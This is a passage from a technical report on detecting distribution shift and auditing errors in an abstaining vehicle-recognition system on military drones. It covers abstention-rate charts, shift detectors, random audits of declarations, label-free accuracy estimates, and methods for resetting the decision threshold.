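3. Calculate a lower bound on the true coverage at that threshold, using the binomial distribution. With a large sample, the bound is almost equal to the target.
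4. Store the ten thresholds and their ten bounds. The detector no longer needs the reference sample.

In the field, the detector measures coverage at each of the ten thresholds over the latest window of k images. Coverage at or below the bound is a violation, and the size of the violation is the bound minus the coverage. The detector averages these sizes over all ten thresholds, counting zero where the bound holds. It then uses a t-test to check whether the average, V, is significantly greater than zero, and raises an alarm if it is.

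With four thresholds instead of ten, a window might look like this:

| Lower bound | Coverage in the window | Size of violation |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| 40% | 36% | 4 points |
| 20% | 21% | 0 |

V is 39 ÷ 4, or about 9.8 points.

The extra thresholds can reveal a change that doesn't show at the threshold in use. Bar-Shalom and colleagues show this with 1,000 pictures of objects outside ImageNet's classes. The bound held at 90% coverage, so a system using that threshold would have abstained about as often as before. At stricter thresholds the bounds failed, by the most at around 40% coverage. Fewer of the new objects got very high scores, but about as many as before scored high enough to be declared. The detector did relatively poorly when it used only one target coverage.

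They fitted the detector to 49,000 ImageNet photographs and tested it on windows drawn from another 1,000, with and without changes such as noise, rotation, zooming out and deliberate attacks on the network. The strongest competing method overall was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which compares the distribution of each softmax output in the window with that in the reference sample. The table gives the results for ResNet50, a widely used network. "Ranking" is the chance that a shifted window gets a higher alarm score than an unshifted one, and "missed" is the share of shifted windows that trigger no alarm when 5% of unshifted windows trigger one.

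| Window | Coverage-based: ranking | KS: ranking | Coverage-based: missed | KS: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 78% | 61% | 84% | 67% |
| 20 | 88% | 73% | 30% | 64% |
| 50 | 95% | 87% | 17% | 27% |
| 100 | 93% | 89% | 20% | 29% |
| 200 | 97% | 94% | 10% | 14% |
| 500 | 98% | 99% | 7% | 4% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 0.9% | 0.9% |

The coverage-based detector has its clearest advantage with windows of 20 to 100 images, and by 500 images the two detectors perform about equally. A 5% false-alarm rate is high, since with windows of 200 it means an average of one false alarm every 4,000 candidates.

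These are averages over many kinds of change, some of them drastic. Zooming out slightly, to 90%, lowered ResNet50's accuracy by less than two points, and the detector needed much larger windows to detect the change. It still missed 46% of shifted windows when each held 200 images, and 31% when each held 500. A drone flying a little higher than in the test would cause a similar change. A late alarm may be acceptable for a shift that harms accuracy so little.

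The t-test probably gives too many false alarms. It treats ten results for each of k images as 10k separate observations, although an image that fails one threshold must also fail every stricter one. V also can't be negative, because it leaves out thresholds where coverage exceeds the bound. An ordinary dip in scores can therefore look highly significant. The figures in the table avoid this problem because they use an alarm level set from the unshifted windows, and an engineer could do the same with spare test data.

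The detector needs very little computation. With a reference sample of a million images, it checked a window of ten in about half a millisecond, while the KS test took 97 seconds. Other detectors can also be fast if the reference sample is small, but this one keeps only twenty numbers from a sample of any size, which suits a small computer on a drone.

Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tested other window detectors on aerial photographs. They trained networks on one collection of scenes and applied them to two others. In the harder case, the smallest network's accuracy fell from 98% to 84%. Detection generally improved as windows grew from 16 to 64 images, but the methods differed widely. With only 16 images, one test from the same family as KS still did well, while another method missed most shifts. The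 study scored detectors only on shifted windows, so a detector that gave frequent false alarms would also score well.

Almansour and Tonguz also tried judging each image separately. This took between 0.1 and 4 milliseconds and required no waiting, but in the harder case it had only a 71% to 77% chance of ranking a shifted image above an unshifted one. Their timings leave out how long it takes to fill a window, since that depends on the mission. For a drone that encounters a dozen vehicles a day, filling a window would take far longer than any computing.

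### Falls in the rate

Crews are likely to notice a large rise in abstentions without a chart, because analysts receive more cases than they can handle. Everyone may welcome a fall without questioning it, because it reduces the analysts' workload. But a fall can also indicate a problem, as it did when the new camera doubled the network's outputs.

Suppose the abstention rate in the baseline example falls from 20% to 12.5%. If it falls because 95% of views are now clear, selective error also falls, from 2% to 1.2%. If it falls because a new sensor has inflated the scores, then for every 10,000 candidates, the system makes 750 declarations it would previously have withheld. If a fifth of those are wrong, selective error rises to 3.5%.

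Control limits can detect both rises and falls in the abstention rate, and a second CUSUM with p₁ below the baseline can detect falls. The main version of the coverage-based detector can't detect a fall, because it counts only coverage below the bound. Bar-Shalom and colleagues describe an extension that also counts coverage above an upper bound, but they kept it in an appendix because none of their experiments produced such a rise in confidence. However, their shifts mostly degraded or replaced the images, while a military system must also handle new sensors and enemy decoys.

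### What to log

Monitoring depends on what the system records at the time, since nobody can reconstruct a missing score months later. The log should contain, for every candidate:

| Entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Score for every class | Shows changes at thresholds other than the one in use |
| Top label, and whether the system declared it | Gives the abstention rate for each class |
| Track number | Identifies repeated frames of one vehicle |
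| Sensor, mode and viewing angle | Separates equipment faults from changes on the ground |
| Place and time | Links changes to terrain, weather and daylight |
| Software version, threshold and prescreener setting | Keeps results from different configurations apart |

An update can change the scale of the scores without changing accuracy, so a chart that spans two software versions may raise an alarm unrelated to the theater. The crew should start a new chart, with a new baseline, after each update or change of prescreener setting. The US Defense Department's toolkit on responsible AI, Tradewind AI's *Overview of RAI Activities Throughout the Product Life Cycle*, calls for continuous monitoring of drift and of changes in operational context, which would be difficult without most of these entries.

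### Dividing the rate

A single abstention rate for the whole theater can hide a fault in one part of it. Suppose five sensors each supply 200 independent candidates, and one sensor's abstention rate rises to 35% while the others stay at 20%. The overall rate is 23%, just inside the upper limit of 23.8% for 1,000 candidates, even though the faulty sensor's rate is well above its own limit of 28.5%. Changes can also cancel out. If one sensor's rate rises to 30% and another's falls to 10%, the overall rate stays at 20%, although both sensors are outside their limits.

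Abstention rates should also be calculated separately for each area, since one valley may have snow while the next is clear. The rate for each class is calculated by taking the candidates with that top label and finding the share on which the system abstained. If the enemy introduces a vehicle that resembles a T-72, any change in the abstention rate will be concentrated among candidates with T-72 as the top label, and it may be too small to notice in the overall rate.

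Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, found a related approach useful for classifiers that label exchanges with a language model as safe or unsafe. They run a separate sequential test for each label, because harmful material that the classifier passes doesn't affect the number of items it blocks. They set the alarm levels on data without drift to give a chosen rate of false alarms. When they gradually added a new kind of harmful material, the tests raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new material made up about 11.5% of the traffic. Their tests monitor an estimate of error that is trained on labelled examples and uses the network's internal state, so an abstention rate split by class might not perform as well.

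Dividing the data too finely makes the monitor useless. Five sensors, four areas and ten classes give 200 combinations, so 1,000 candidates would average only five per combination. Even with enough data, checking 200 rates against three-standard-error limits would produce at least one false alarm about 42% of the time. Checking sensors, areas and classes separately involves only 19 rates and reduces that chance to about 5%. Each sensor and class also needs its own baseline from the test, because a system may normally abstain on 10% of bulldozers and 30% of tanks.

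Engineers can adjust the rate for the mix of cases instead of dividing it. Hospitals do this because a surgeon who takes on sicker patients should expect more deaths. In *Modeling the patient mix for risk-adjusted CUSUM charts*, Wittenberg (2022) simulated over 100,000 scenarios based on heart surgery and found that a change in the patient mix can considerably alter the number of false alarms even on an adjusted chart. Leaving out the adjustment can be worse. In one setting simulated in *Risk-adjusted zero-inflated Poisson CUSUM charts for monitoring influenza surveillance data*, an unadjusted chart designed to give a false alarm every 400 cases gave one every 267 to 296.

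Adjusting a recognition system's abstention chart for the mix of clear and obscured views can hide the change that matters. Suppose the log recorded whether each view was clear or obscured, and the chart was adjusted using expected abstention rates of 10% for clear views and 60% for obscured ones. In theater A, the actual rates would match these, so the adjusted chart would show no change even though selective error had risen from 2% to 5%. A crew that adjusts for the mix should therefore keep an unadjusted chart as well.

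### Limited communications

A drone under jamming may be unable to send its images, but it can monitor itself and send a summary. A CUSUM is a single number that the onboard computer updates after each vehicle. The coverage-based detector needs only eleven counts per window: the total number of candidates and the number above each of the ten thresholds. The counts fit in 22 bytes, and a label for the sensor, area, time and software version adds a few more.

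Combining reports from several aircraft shortens the delay in detecting a change. If each of ten drones meets 12 vehicles a day, a CUSUM with an alarm level of 6.3 would take about two months to detect a rise in the abstention rate to 25% using one drone's data, but about six days using the combined data. This works only if the change affects all ten drones. The combined data would dilute the effect of a fault in one drone's camera, so operators should also keep a separate chart for each aircraft.

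Summaries also restrict later analysis, because analysts who receive only a drone's total abstentions can't divide them by class or recompute coverage at another threshold. The aircraft should store the full log and transfer it after landing, when bandwidth is no longer a constraint. A drone that doesn't come back, such as an attack drone that destroys itself on impact, leaves only the data it transmitted in flight.

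The missing reports are unlikely to be a random sample. Jamming, bad weather and enemy fire are most common where conditions differ most from the test, so aircraft there are the most likely to lose contact. The reports that arrive could show an abstention rate close to 20% while the rate among the missing reports is much higher. Numbering the reports would at least let the crew see how many are missing and from which areas.

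## What can an abstention rate fail to show?

A crew can measure its abstention rate precisely and still draw the wrong conclusion. In theater B, look-alike vehicles multiply the errors while the rate stays level, so the crew gets no warning. In theater C, a sensor setting doubles the rate although errors become rarer, which sets off an unnecessary alarm. Control limits can't prevent either mistake, since the rate in theater B has no change to detect and the change in theater C is real.

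### Harmless changes

Many changes to an image hardly affect a recognizer's accuracy. *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models* (Ginsberg, 2023) gives the example of blacking out the corners of pictures of handwritten digits. The digits sit in the middle, so a simple network still gets nearly all of them right, even though a monitor that compared pixels would find a change in every picture.

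People can't always tell by eye which changes are harmless. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, trained a small network on clean digits and tested it on digits they had blurred, drawn a zigzag over or moved within the frame. Only moving the digits, which looks like the mildest change, consistently raised the error rate by more than the 10 points they tolerated. When they added three levels of fog to photographs, only the heaviest did consistent harm.

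If engineers know what changed, they can test its effect directly. In theater C, they could apply the new sensor setting to the labelled range images and count the errors. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes a general version of this test. The method reproduces both the change in the population and any faults in the data on a labelled baseline, then estimates the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In tests with simulated faults, treating the two causes separately generally improved both estimates. The method only works for changes that engineers can observe and imitate, so it can't test the effect of a vehicle nobody has identified yet.

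### Offsetting changes and deception

The abstention rate can also stay level because two changes cancel out. Suppose clearer weather reduces the number of obscured candidates from 2,000 to 1,000 out of 10,000, while the enemy introduces 1,000 vehicles of a new type. The system abstains on 60% of the new vehicles, which is better than in theater B, and mislabels the other 400. The clearer weather removes 600 abstentions, and the new vehicles add 600.

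An enemy can also deliberately raise the abstention rate. If 2,500 crude decoys join the usual 10,000 candidates and the system abstains on 80% of the decoys, analysts receive twice as many cases as before. If a commander lowered the threshold to reduce the analysts' workload, the system would make declarations on some of those decoys instead of abstaining.

Imitation lowers the abstention rate. Suppose the enemy takes 1,000 vehicles out from under trees and nets, disguises them as trucks and drives them in the open. The system now abstains on 10% of them instead of 60%, and it wrongly declares the other 900 to be trucks.

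| Situation | Abstention rate | Selective error |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 20% | 2% |
| Clearer weather and a new vehicle | 20% | 6.5% |
| Crude decoys | 32% | 7.8% |
| Disguised vehicles | 15% | 12.0% |

Splitting the abstention rate by type of view would reveal the new vehicle if it appeared in the open, because the rate on clear views would rise from 10% to about 16%. The split wouldn't reveal the disguised vehicles, because the system treats them like any other truck in clear view.

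### Estimating accuracy without labels

Engineers can try to estimate the error rate itself from unlabelled field data, but every method relies on an assumption about the shift. Averaging the confidence scores works only while they remain true probabilities, so it fails when a shift makes the network overconfident. Thresholded confidence, the method of Garg and colleagues, needs only the share of cases below a chosen score to keep matching the error rate. They compared the two after first rescaling the networks' outputs so that confidence matched accuracy as closely as possible on the original data. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true forced-choice accuracy, in percentage points:

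| Images | Average confidence | Thresholded confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted ImageNet photographs | 8.5 | 2.5 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 2.7 |
| Living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 4.0 |
| Living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 14.5 |
| Objects, familiar subgroups | 16.1 | 10.2 |
| Objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 20.1 |

The rows for new subgroups are the closest to a change in enemy equipment, such as when a network that learned the class "tank" from a few models is then shown a different one. With an estimate that is off by 14 or 20 points, a commander can't tell whether selective error is 2% or 12%.

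Garg and colleagues show when thresholded confidence works by analyzing a simplified classifier that uses one reliable clue and one that merely tends to accompany the right answer. For a vehicle, these might be the shape of its hull and the ground it was parked on. Thresholded confidence still estimates accuracy correctly if the ground stops matching the vehicle, but overestimates it if the strongest examples of the reliable clue disappear, perhaps because every vehicle is now farther away.

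A different approach is to reweight the test data until they resemble the field. Białek, Kuberski and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, call their version Probabilistic Adaptive Performance Estimation (PAPE). It works as follows:

1. Train a separate classifier to tell test cases from field cases.
2. Use its output to weight each test case by how common such cases are in the field, divided by how common they were in the test.
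3. With these weights, use the test labels to calculate how often answers with each score should be right in the field.
4. Average those probabilities over the field cases.

In theater A, clear views are half as common as on the range and obscured views are three times as common. Suppose 900 clear and 100 obscured test candidates scored 0.90, and the system was right on 99% of the clear ones and 89% of the obscured ones. On the range, a score of 0.90 meant a 98% chance of being right. After weighting to match theater A, the 900 clear candidates count as 450 and the 100 obscured ones as 300, and the chance falls to 95%. With accurate weights, the same correction at every score would recover theater A's selective error of 5%.

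PAPE assumes covariate shift in the strict sense. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2025) point out in a presentation of the method that it may fail if familiar inputs change their meaning or new kinds of input appear. Which of these happens in theater B depends on how the new vehicle looks. If it looks exactly like a known one, the weights hardly change and the estimate stays near 2%. If it looks different, there are no similar test cases to weight.

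Białek and colleagues tested PAPE on over 900 combinations of models and US census data, in batches of 2,000 people. They measured each method's average error in estimating accuracy, in units of the chance variation between batches:

| Method | Average error |
|---|---|
| PAPE | 0.97 |
| The same without weights | 1.08 |
| Thresholded confidence | 1.58 |
| Assuming that accuracy hasn't changed | 1.62 |

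Thresholded confidence did best on Garg and colleagues' images, but here it barely beat ignoring the shift, so a method's record on one kind of data is weak evidence of how it will perform on another. The published 2025 version of the PAPE paper limits its claims to two-class problems with tabular data, so PAPE's value for vehicle images is unknown. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026), which deals with images, also assumes covariate shift and an unchanged list of classes.

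*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) reports that some estimators also raise alarms over harmless shifts, because they assume that error must be higher on new data than on the training data.

### Training networks to disagree

Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, test whether the training data still determine the answers on field images. If they do, a second network that fits the training data should have trouble giving different answers in the field. If it can easily give different answers there, the original network's answers depended on arbitrary details of its training. Their detector, the Detectron, has four steps:

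1. Take a small batch of n unlabelled field images.
2. Train a new network of the same design to agree with the training labels and to disagree with the original network on the field images. Each disagreement carries a weight of 1 ÷ (n + 1), so disagreeing on the whole batch is worth less than one right answer on the training data.
3. Train up to four more networks in the same way, each on the field images where no earlier network has disagreed.
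4. Compare the share of images with a disagreement to the shares from 100 trial runs on unshifted images. Raise an alarm if it exceeds 95% of them.

A second version of the detector, which measures how undecided the networks are as a group, performed better overall. The table shows how often that version detected three real shifts, compared with the best of seven other methods for each shift and batch size. All the methods had a false-alarm rate of 5%.

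| New data | Detectron, 10 cases | Best other, 10 cases | Detectron, 50 cases | Best other, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New photographs in the style of CIFAR-10 | 35% | 33% | 92% | 74% |
| Tissue images from another hospital | 97% | 42% | 100% | 89% |
| Heart patients in other places | 45% | 15% | 100% | 98% |

Detecting a shift from 10 cases would be valuable to a crew that meets a dozen vehicles a day. But all three shifts lowered accuracy, so the table can't show how often the detector raises no alarm after a harmless shift. Each check also requires training several networks, which a drone's computer could hardly do in flight.

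Ginsberg and colleagues assume covariate shift, arguing that no other kind of shift can be identified without labels. Their detector would probably miss the look-alike in theater B. Its images resemble training images of a known vehicle, so the new networks couldn't disagree about them without also misclassifying the known vehicle.

### Why field labels are biased

Reliable error rates require labels, but the labels a crew collects in normal work come from the candidates on which the system abstained, because those are the ones people review. The system's declarations, which include all of its confident errors, go forward without the same check.

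On the range, this arrangement would produce 2,000 reviewed cases and leave 8,000 declarations unchecked. The reviewed cases all score below the threshold, so they can be used to estimate how often the system would have been wrong if it had answered them, but not how often it is wrong above the threshold. Weighting can't correct this, because no high-scoring case has any chance of review. More reviews of the same kind would only make the estimate of the below-threshold error rate more precise.

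Reviewing abstentions can still give a useful warning. In theater B, the system abstains on 200 of the new vehicles, and an analyst may recognize some of them as a type that isn't on the system's list. But the analyst can't tell from those cases whether the system has declared another 80 such vehicles or another 800.

Checking only the declarations that look suspicious introduces a different bias. It overstates the error rate if people are good at spotting mistakes, and it misses the most convincing imitations.

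### Auditing declarations at random

A random audit avoids this problem. The computer randomly selects a small share of declarations as the system makes them, and someone then establishes what each target was. Because every declaration has the same chance of selection, the error rate in the sample estimates selective error whatever the kind of shift.

Suppose auditors raise an alarm if they find at least 6 errors in 100 declarations, or at least 12 in 300. For independent declarations, the chance of an alarm is:

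| Theater | True selective error | 100 audited | 300 audited |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| Range | 2% | 1.6% | 1.9% |
| A | 5% | 38% | 82% |
| B | 11.8% | 98% | over 99.9% |

An audit of 100 declarations would almost certainly reveal the problem in theater B, which abstention counts could never do. The audit would add only 5% to the work of reviewing 2,000 abstentions, if each case took the same time.

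Auditors can learn more from the same effort by checking risky declarations more often, as long as they know each declaration's chance of selection. If they check 1% of clear views and 10% of obscured ones, each error they find in a clear view stands for 100 wrong declarations, and each error in an obscured view stands for 10. Finding one error in the clear views and nine in the obscured views would imply 190 wrong declarations out of 8,000, or 2.4%.

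The audit also needs a better source of truth than the image the system used. In the Bloomberg figures on Maven, human analysts identified objects correctly 84% of the time. On the range, analysts of that standard would mislabel almost 16% of the declared targets that the system got right, which would obscure its own error rate of 2%. In theater B, if the look-alike fooled the analysts too, they would disagree with the system slightly less often than on the range, and the system would appear to have improved. A second sensor, a closer pass or a report from the ground would give more independent evidence. Auditors should work without seeing the system's label, since it could influence their judgment.

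### Establishing the truth after a strike

A strike can destroy the evidence an audit needs. Fire and blast may remove the features that distinguish one vehicle from another, and a later image may show that something burned but not what it was. The wreck may lie in enemy territory, or the enemy may tow it away. Someone who knows what the system declared may also interpret the debris to fit that declaration.

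Engineers can save all imagery from before the strike and, if time allows, get a second view of the objects in the declarations selected for audit, but some cases will remain unresolved. Suppose auditors select 300 declarations, find 6 wrong and can't determine the truth for 60. Leaving out the 60 gives an error rate of 2.5%, but the true rate in the sample could be anywhere from 2% to 22%. Reporting the whole range is safer, because struck and partly hidden vehicles are the hardest to identify afterwards and the unresolved cases are therefore unlikely to be typical.

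### Tracking error as labels arrive

Audit results may arrive a few at a time over months. If auditors calculate an ordinary confidence limit after each one, they give themselves many chances of a false alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas designed a test for this situation:

1. Use the labelled test data to calculate an upper bound on the original error rate.
2. Add a tolerance for changes too small to matter.
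3. After each new label or batch, calculate a lower bound on the field error rate. The bound must be wide enough to hold at all times with a chosen probability.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the figure from step 2.

The test's chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a limit the user chooses, whatever form the shift takes. Labels can arrive late, but they must be representative of the declarations whose error rate the crew wants to know, so the test still needs a random audit.

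The betting test for abstentions gives a rough estimate of how many labels this takes. Suppose the highest acceptable selective error is 3%. A gambler's stake is multiplied by 1.67 after each wrong declaration and by 0.979 after each right one, so the bet is fair when the error rate is exactly 3%. If the alarm sounds when the stake reaches 20 times its initial value, detecting theater A's error rate of 5% would take roughly 520 audited declarations, and detecting theater B's 11.8% would take roughly 70. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay varies inversely with the size of the rise in error.

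When conditions keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas track the average error since monitoring began, so a long stable period can hide a recent change. After 2,000 audited declarations at 2%, the average wouldn't reach 3% until about 230 declarations into theater B's conditions. They suggest starting a new test at every observation and stopping at the first alarm, but this weakens the guarantee. If each test's chance of a false alarm is limited to 5%, the tests together guarantee only that false alarms come at least 20 labels apart on average. Lowering the limit to 0.1% raises that minimum to 1,000 labels but slows detection.

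Unlabelled cases can make a small audit more precise. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* uses another model to guess the missing labels, then uses the audited cases to correct the guesses. In its simplest form, the estimate is

(apparent error on unaudited cases) + (true error on audited cases − apparent error on audited cases)

where "apparent error" treats the second model's labels as the truth. Suppose the second model disagrees with 9% of the unaudited declarations and 8% of the audited ones, while the auditors find that 12% of the audited ones are wrong. The estimate is 9% + 12% − 8% = 13%.

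A good second model reduces the random variation in the estimate, so an alarm can come earlier. If a decoy fools both models, most of that advantage disappears, but the estimate remains right on average because the audit corrects it. The limit on false alarms doesn't depend on the second model's quality. The method needs some true labels in every monitoring period.

### Reading the two rates together

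Before combining the two rates, a crew should check how much the audit can rule out. Two errors in 100 audited declarations match the baseline of 2%, but selective error could still be as high as about 6%, at 95% confidence. That range includes theater A. With an audit large enough to separate the cases, the combinations suggest the following:

| Abstention rate | Audited error | Most likely explanations |
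|---|---|---|
| Near baseline | Near baseline | Conditions resemble the test, or the prescreener is missing the vehicles that differ |
| Near baseline | Higher | A look-alike, a good decoy, or changes that cancel in the abstention rate |
| Higher | Near baseline or lower | Lower scores in much the same order, or difficult cases that the system correctly withholds |
| Higher | Higher | More obscured views, degraded images or many crude decoys |
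| Lower | Near baseline or lower | Easier conditions |
| Lower | Higher | Inflated scores from a new sensor, or disguised vehicles |

The audited errors can help engineers choose between explanations in the same row. If most of the errors have the same label, a look-alike or decoy is the most likely cause. If they have many different labels but come from one sensor, engineers should first check that sensor and its settings.

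## How can a threshold be reset for a new theater?

If monitoring or an audit suggests that the old threshold no longer suits the theater, engineers can choose a new one without altering the recognition model, though someone with authority must approve the change. They can aim to restore the old abstention rate or the old selective error, and the two aims may require moving the threshold in opposite directions. The available methods need different data and fail in different ways:

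| Method | Data from the theater | What it restores | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the old abstention rate | Scores | Analysts' workload | Selective error may rise |
| Test on a local labelled sample | Declarations with known truth | Selective error | Labels are scarce, and conditions may change again |
| Reweight the test data | Unlabelled images | Selective error, if familiar images keep their meaning | New vehicles, or few similar test cases |
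| Correct the class frequencies | Top labels | Selective error, if each class looks as before | Camouflage and new classes |
| Adjust continuously | A stream of labels | Average error over a long period | Late, missing or manipulated labels |
| Abstain on unfamiliar images | Unlabelled images | Protection from unfamiliar inputs | Lost coverage, and look-alikes still pass |

### Matching the old abstention rate

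To restore an abstention rate of 20%, engineers sort recent field scores and set the threshold at the score that 80% of candidates reach. This takes little data, since 400 independent candidates give the new rate a standard error of 2 percentage points.

In theater A, where most views are obscured, the system makes 600 declarations per 1,000 candidates at the old threshold, and 30 of them are wrong. To match the old rate of 800 declarations per 1,000, the threshold must be lowered to admit 200 more. These candidates scored too low to pass before, so their error rate should be higher than that of the first 600. If it is 15%, they add 30 errors, and selective error rises from 5% to 7.5%.

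Restoring the old error rate of 2% would require a higher threshold. Suppose the system could keep all 360 declarations of clear views and drop obscured ones until the error rate fell to 2%. If the obscured declarations it kept were still wrong 11% of the time, it could keep only 40 of them.

| Choice in theater A | Declarations per 1,000 | Abstention rate | Wrong declarations | Selective error |
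|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the old threshold | 600 | 40% | 30 | 5% |
| Match the old abstention rate | 800 | 20% | 60 | 7.5% |
| Restore the old selective error | 400 | 60% | 8 | 2% |

The last row is only a rough guide, because a real threshold would also remove some clear views, and the obscured views it kept would probably be better than average.

If analysts can review only 200 of every 1,000 cases, the last choice leaves 400 cases unreviewed. A commander can still leave those cases unlabeled. With a lower threshold, the system would label some of them, but often incorrectly.

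Matching the abstention rate works in theater C, where a sensor setting lowered every score without changing the order. The new threshold selects the same 8,000 of 10,000 candidates as on the range, and 160 of those declarations are wrong, as before. In theater B, the abstention rate already equals the baseline, so matching it doesn't change the threshold, and selective error stays at 11.8%. Engineers should use rate matching only when they know that a setting or software update has rescaled the scores.

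### A labelled sample from the theater

A labelled sample from the theater gives a direct measure of selective error, the error rate among the system's declarations, whatever the kind of shift. The sample has to come from a random audit of declarations, because the abstentions that analysts review provide little information about errors above the threshold.

Suppose engineers fix a new threshold and then audit 149 independent declarations without finding an error. If the true selective error were 2%, the chance of this would be 0.98¹⁴⁹, or just under 5%. They can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that selective error is at or below 2%. If they want to allow for some errors, they must choose the larger sample in advance:

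| Errors allowed | Declarations needed | Chance that a system with 1% true error passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 149 | 22% |
| 1 | 236 | 32% |
| 2 | 313 | 39% |
| 3 | 386 | 46% |

A system with a true error rate of 1%, half the allowed rate, still fails the smallest test almost four times out of five, so failure is weak evidence that the threshold is bad. To give such a system about a 90% chance of passing, engineers would need a test with roughly 1,270 declarations and could allow up to 17 errors.

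A drone that encounters 12 vehicles a day in theater A declares about seven of them, so it would take three weeks to produce 149 declarations, even if auditors could determine whether each one was correct. A looser limit of 5% would require only 59 declarations without an error.

Engineers who find one error in 149 declarations can't extend the sample to 236 and test again at the same confidence, because a bad threshold would then have two chances to pass. They need a test designed to be repeated as data accumulate, like the one by Podkopaev and Ramdas.

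The labels they need also depend on whether they raise or lower the threshold. To test a higher threshold, they can reuse the audited declarations that still pass it, although fewer remain. To test a lower one, they also need labels for a random sample of the cases between the two thresholds. Analysts already review these cases as abstentions.

### Trying several thresholds

Trying many thresholds on the same sample and keeping the lowest one that passes also gives bad thresholds extra chances to pass. The simplest correction is the one in Geifman and El-Yaniv's procedure, which here means dividing the 5% by the number of thresholds:

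| Thresholds tried | Declarations needed without an error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 149 |
| 10 | 263 |
| 21 | 299 |

The required count applies only to declarations above the chosen threshold. Testing 21 thresholds instead of one only doubles the required count, because the chance that a threshold passes by luck falls exponentially as the sample grows.

Gogulapati uses a correction of this kind that covers up to 21 candidate thresholds per scoring method, along with every scoring method and sample size he tries. Among the thresholds that accept at least 20 calibration cases and have an upper bound on error below the limit, he picks the one that accepts the most cases.

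Testing thresholds in a fixed order avoids dividing the 5% among them. Engineers start with the strictest threshold, lower it only after it passes, and stop at the first failure. The last threshold to pass is then valid at the full 95% confidence. However, a very strict first threshold may leave too few declarations for it to pass the test, which ends the search immediately. Engineers can also choose a threshold on half of the sample and test only that threshold on the other half.

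### Separate thresholds for classes and conditions

A single threshold can meet an average limit while doing badly on one type of vehicle, but setting one for each class takes many more labelled cases. Han and colleagues calculate how many for classifiers that return a set of possible labels. For each class, the set must include the true label at a chosen rate, with 95% confidence that this holds for all classes at once. At a rate of 90% with 60 classes, this takes at least 74 labelled field cases per class, or 4,440 in total. For ten vehicle types, the same formula gives 57 per class at 90% and 297 at 98%.

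These are the smallest samples that allow any finite threshold, and the resulting thresholds are very cautious. Han and colleagues compared their method with ordinary calibration on the same field labels, in an experiment on recognizing human actions where the test data came from different people than the training data. Their method's prediction sets were 4.4 times as large as those from ordinary calibration with 79 labels per class, and still 2.3 times as large with 149.

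Ordinary calibration gives no such guarantee, and it can make results worse when the sample is small. With thresholds reset using 19 field labels per class, the sets for the worst tenth of classes included the true label 75.7% of the time, compared with 79.3% for thresholds from the original data. The new thresholds did better only at around 42 labels per class. A crew with a handful of labels for each vehicle type may do better to keep the old thresholds.

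The old thresholds failed badly when the sensor also changed. When Han and colleagues applied theirs to another collection of action recordings, the resulting label sets included the true label only 50% of the time, instead of the intended 90%. Using a separate threshold for each class didn't help. The sets held 0.72 labels on average, so at least 28% of them were empty.

Rare classes slow collection further because auditors can't choose which vehicles the enemy uses. Han and colleagues simulated 345 classes, with the most common appearing ten times as often as the rarest, and needed 91 labels for each class. After 31,395 random labels, which would have been enough if every class had appeared equally often, an average of 59% of the classes still lacked a usable threshold.

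Dividing the data by weather or terrain has a similar drawback. Separate guarantees become uninformative when a condition has few data, according to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which tests whether a threshold for a laser-based object detector still meets its error limit when conditions change.

### Reweighting the test data

When field labels are too scarce, engineers can reweight the labelled test data to match the theater's mix of images, as Białek and colleagues do when they estimate accuracy. In theater A, clear views get a weight of 0.5 and obscured views a weight of 3. The 72 errors on clear views count as 36 and the 88 on obscured views as 264, which gives the correct selective error of 5% at the old threshold. Engineers can then raise the threshold until the weighted error falls to 2%.

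Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, used weights of this kind to predict ranges of values. They had 1,503 measurements of the noise from NASA wing sections and wanted ranges that would contain the true value 90% of the time. Over 5,000 random splits of the data, the results were:

| Test data and method | Ranges containing the true value |
|---|---|
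| No shift, no weights | 90.2% |
| Shift, no weights | 82.2% |
| Shift, exact weights | 90.8% |
| Shift, estimated weights | 91.0% |

Like Białek and colleagues, they estimated the weights with a classifier, without using the shifted cases' true values. But they created the shift by resampling the same data, so their assumptions held by design. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) extends weighting to errors among the predictions a system chooses to make, which is closer to what a crew needs.

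Weighting effectively makes the sample smaller. Tibshirani and colleagues use this formula for the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights)

For theater A, the 10,000 test cases are worth 5,000. The loss would be much larger if snowy views made up 1% of the range data and 60% of the theater. Each of the 100 snowy test cases would then have a weight of 60, and the whole sample would be worth only about 277 cases. If the range had no snowy views, weighting could not make up for the missing data.

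Estimated weights can also be unstable. One of the classifiers that Tibshirani and colleagues used was certain that about 2% of cases came from the shifted data. Certainty implies an infinite weight, so they capped the weights. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) notes that capping makes the results less variable but generally introduces bias, and it leaves a full guarantee for estimated weights to future work. *KMM-CP* (2026) instead limits the correction to regions where the test and field data overlap. For a crew, this would mean a system that abstains on everything outside those regions.

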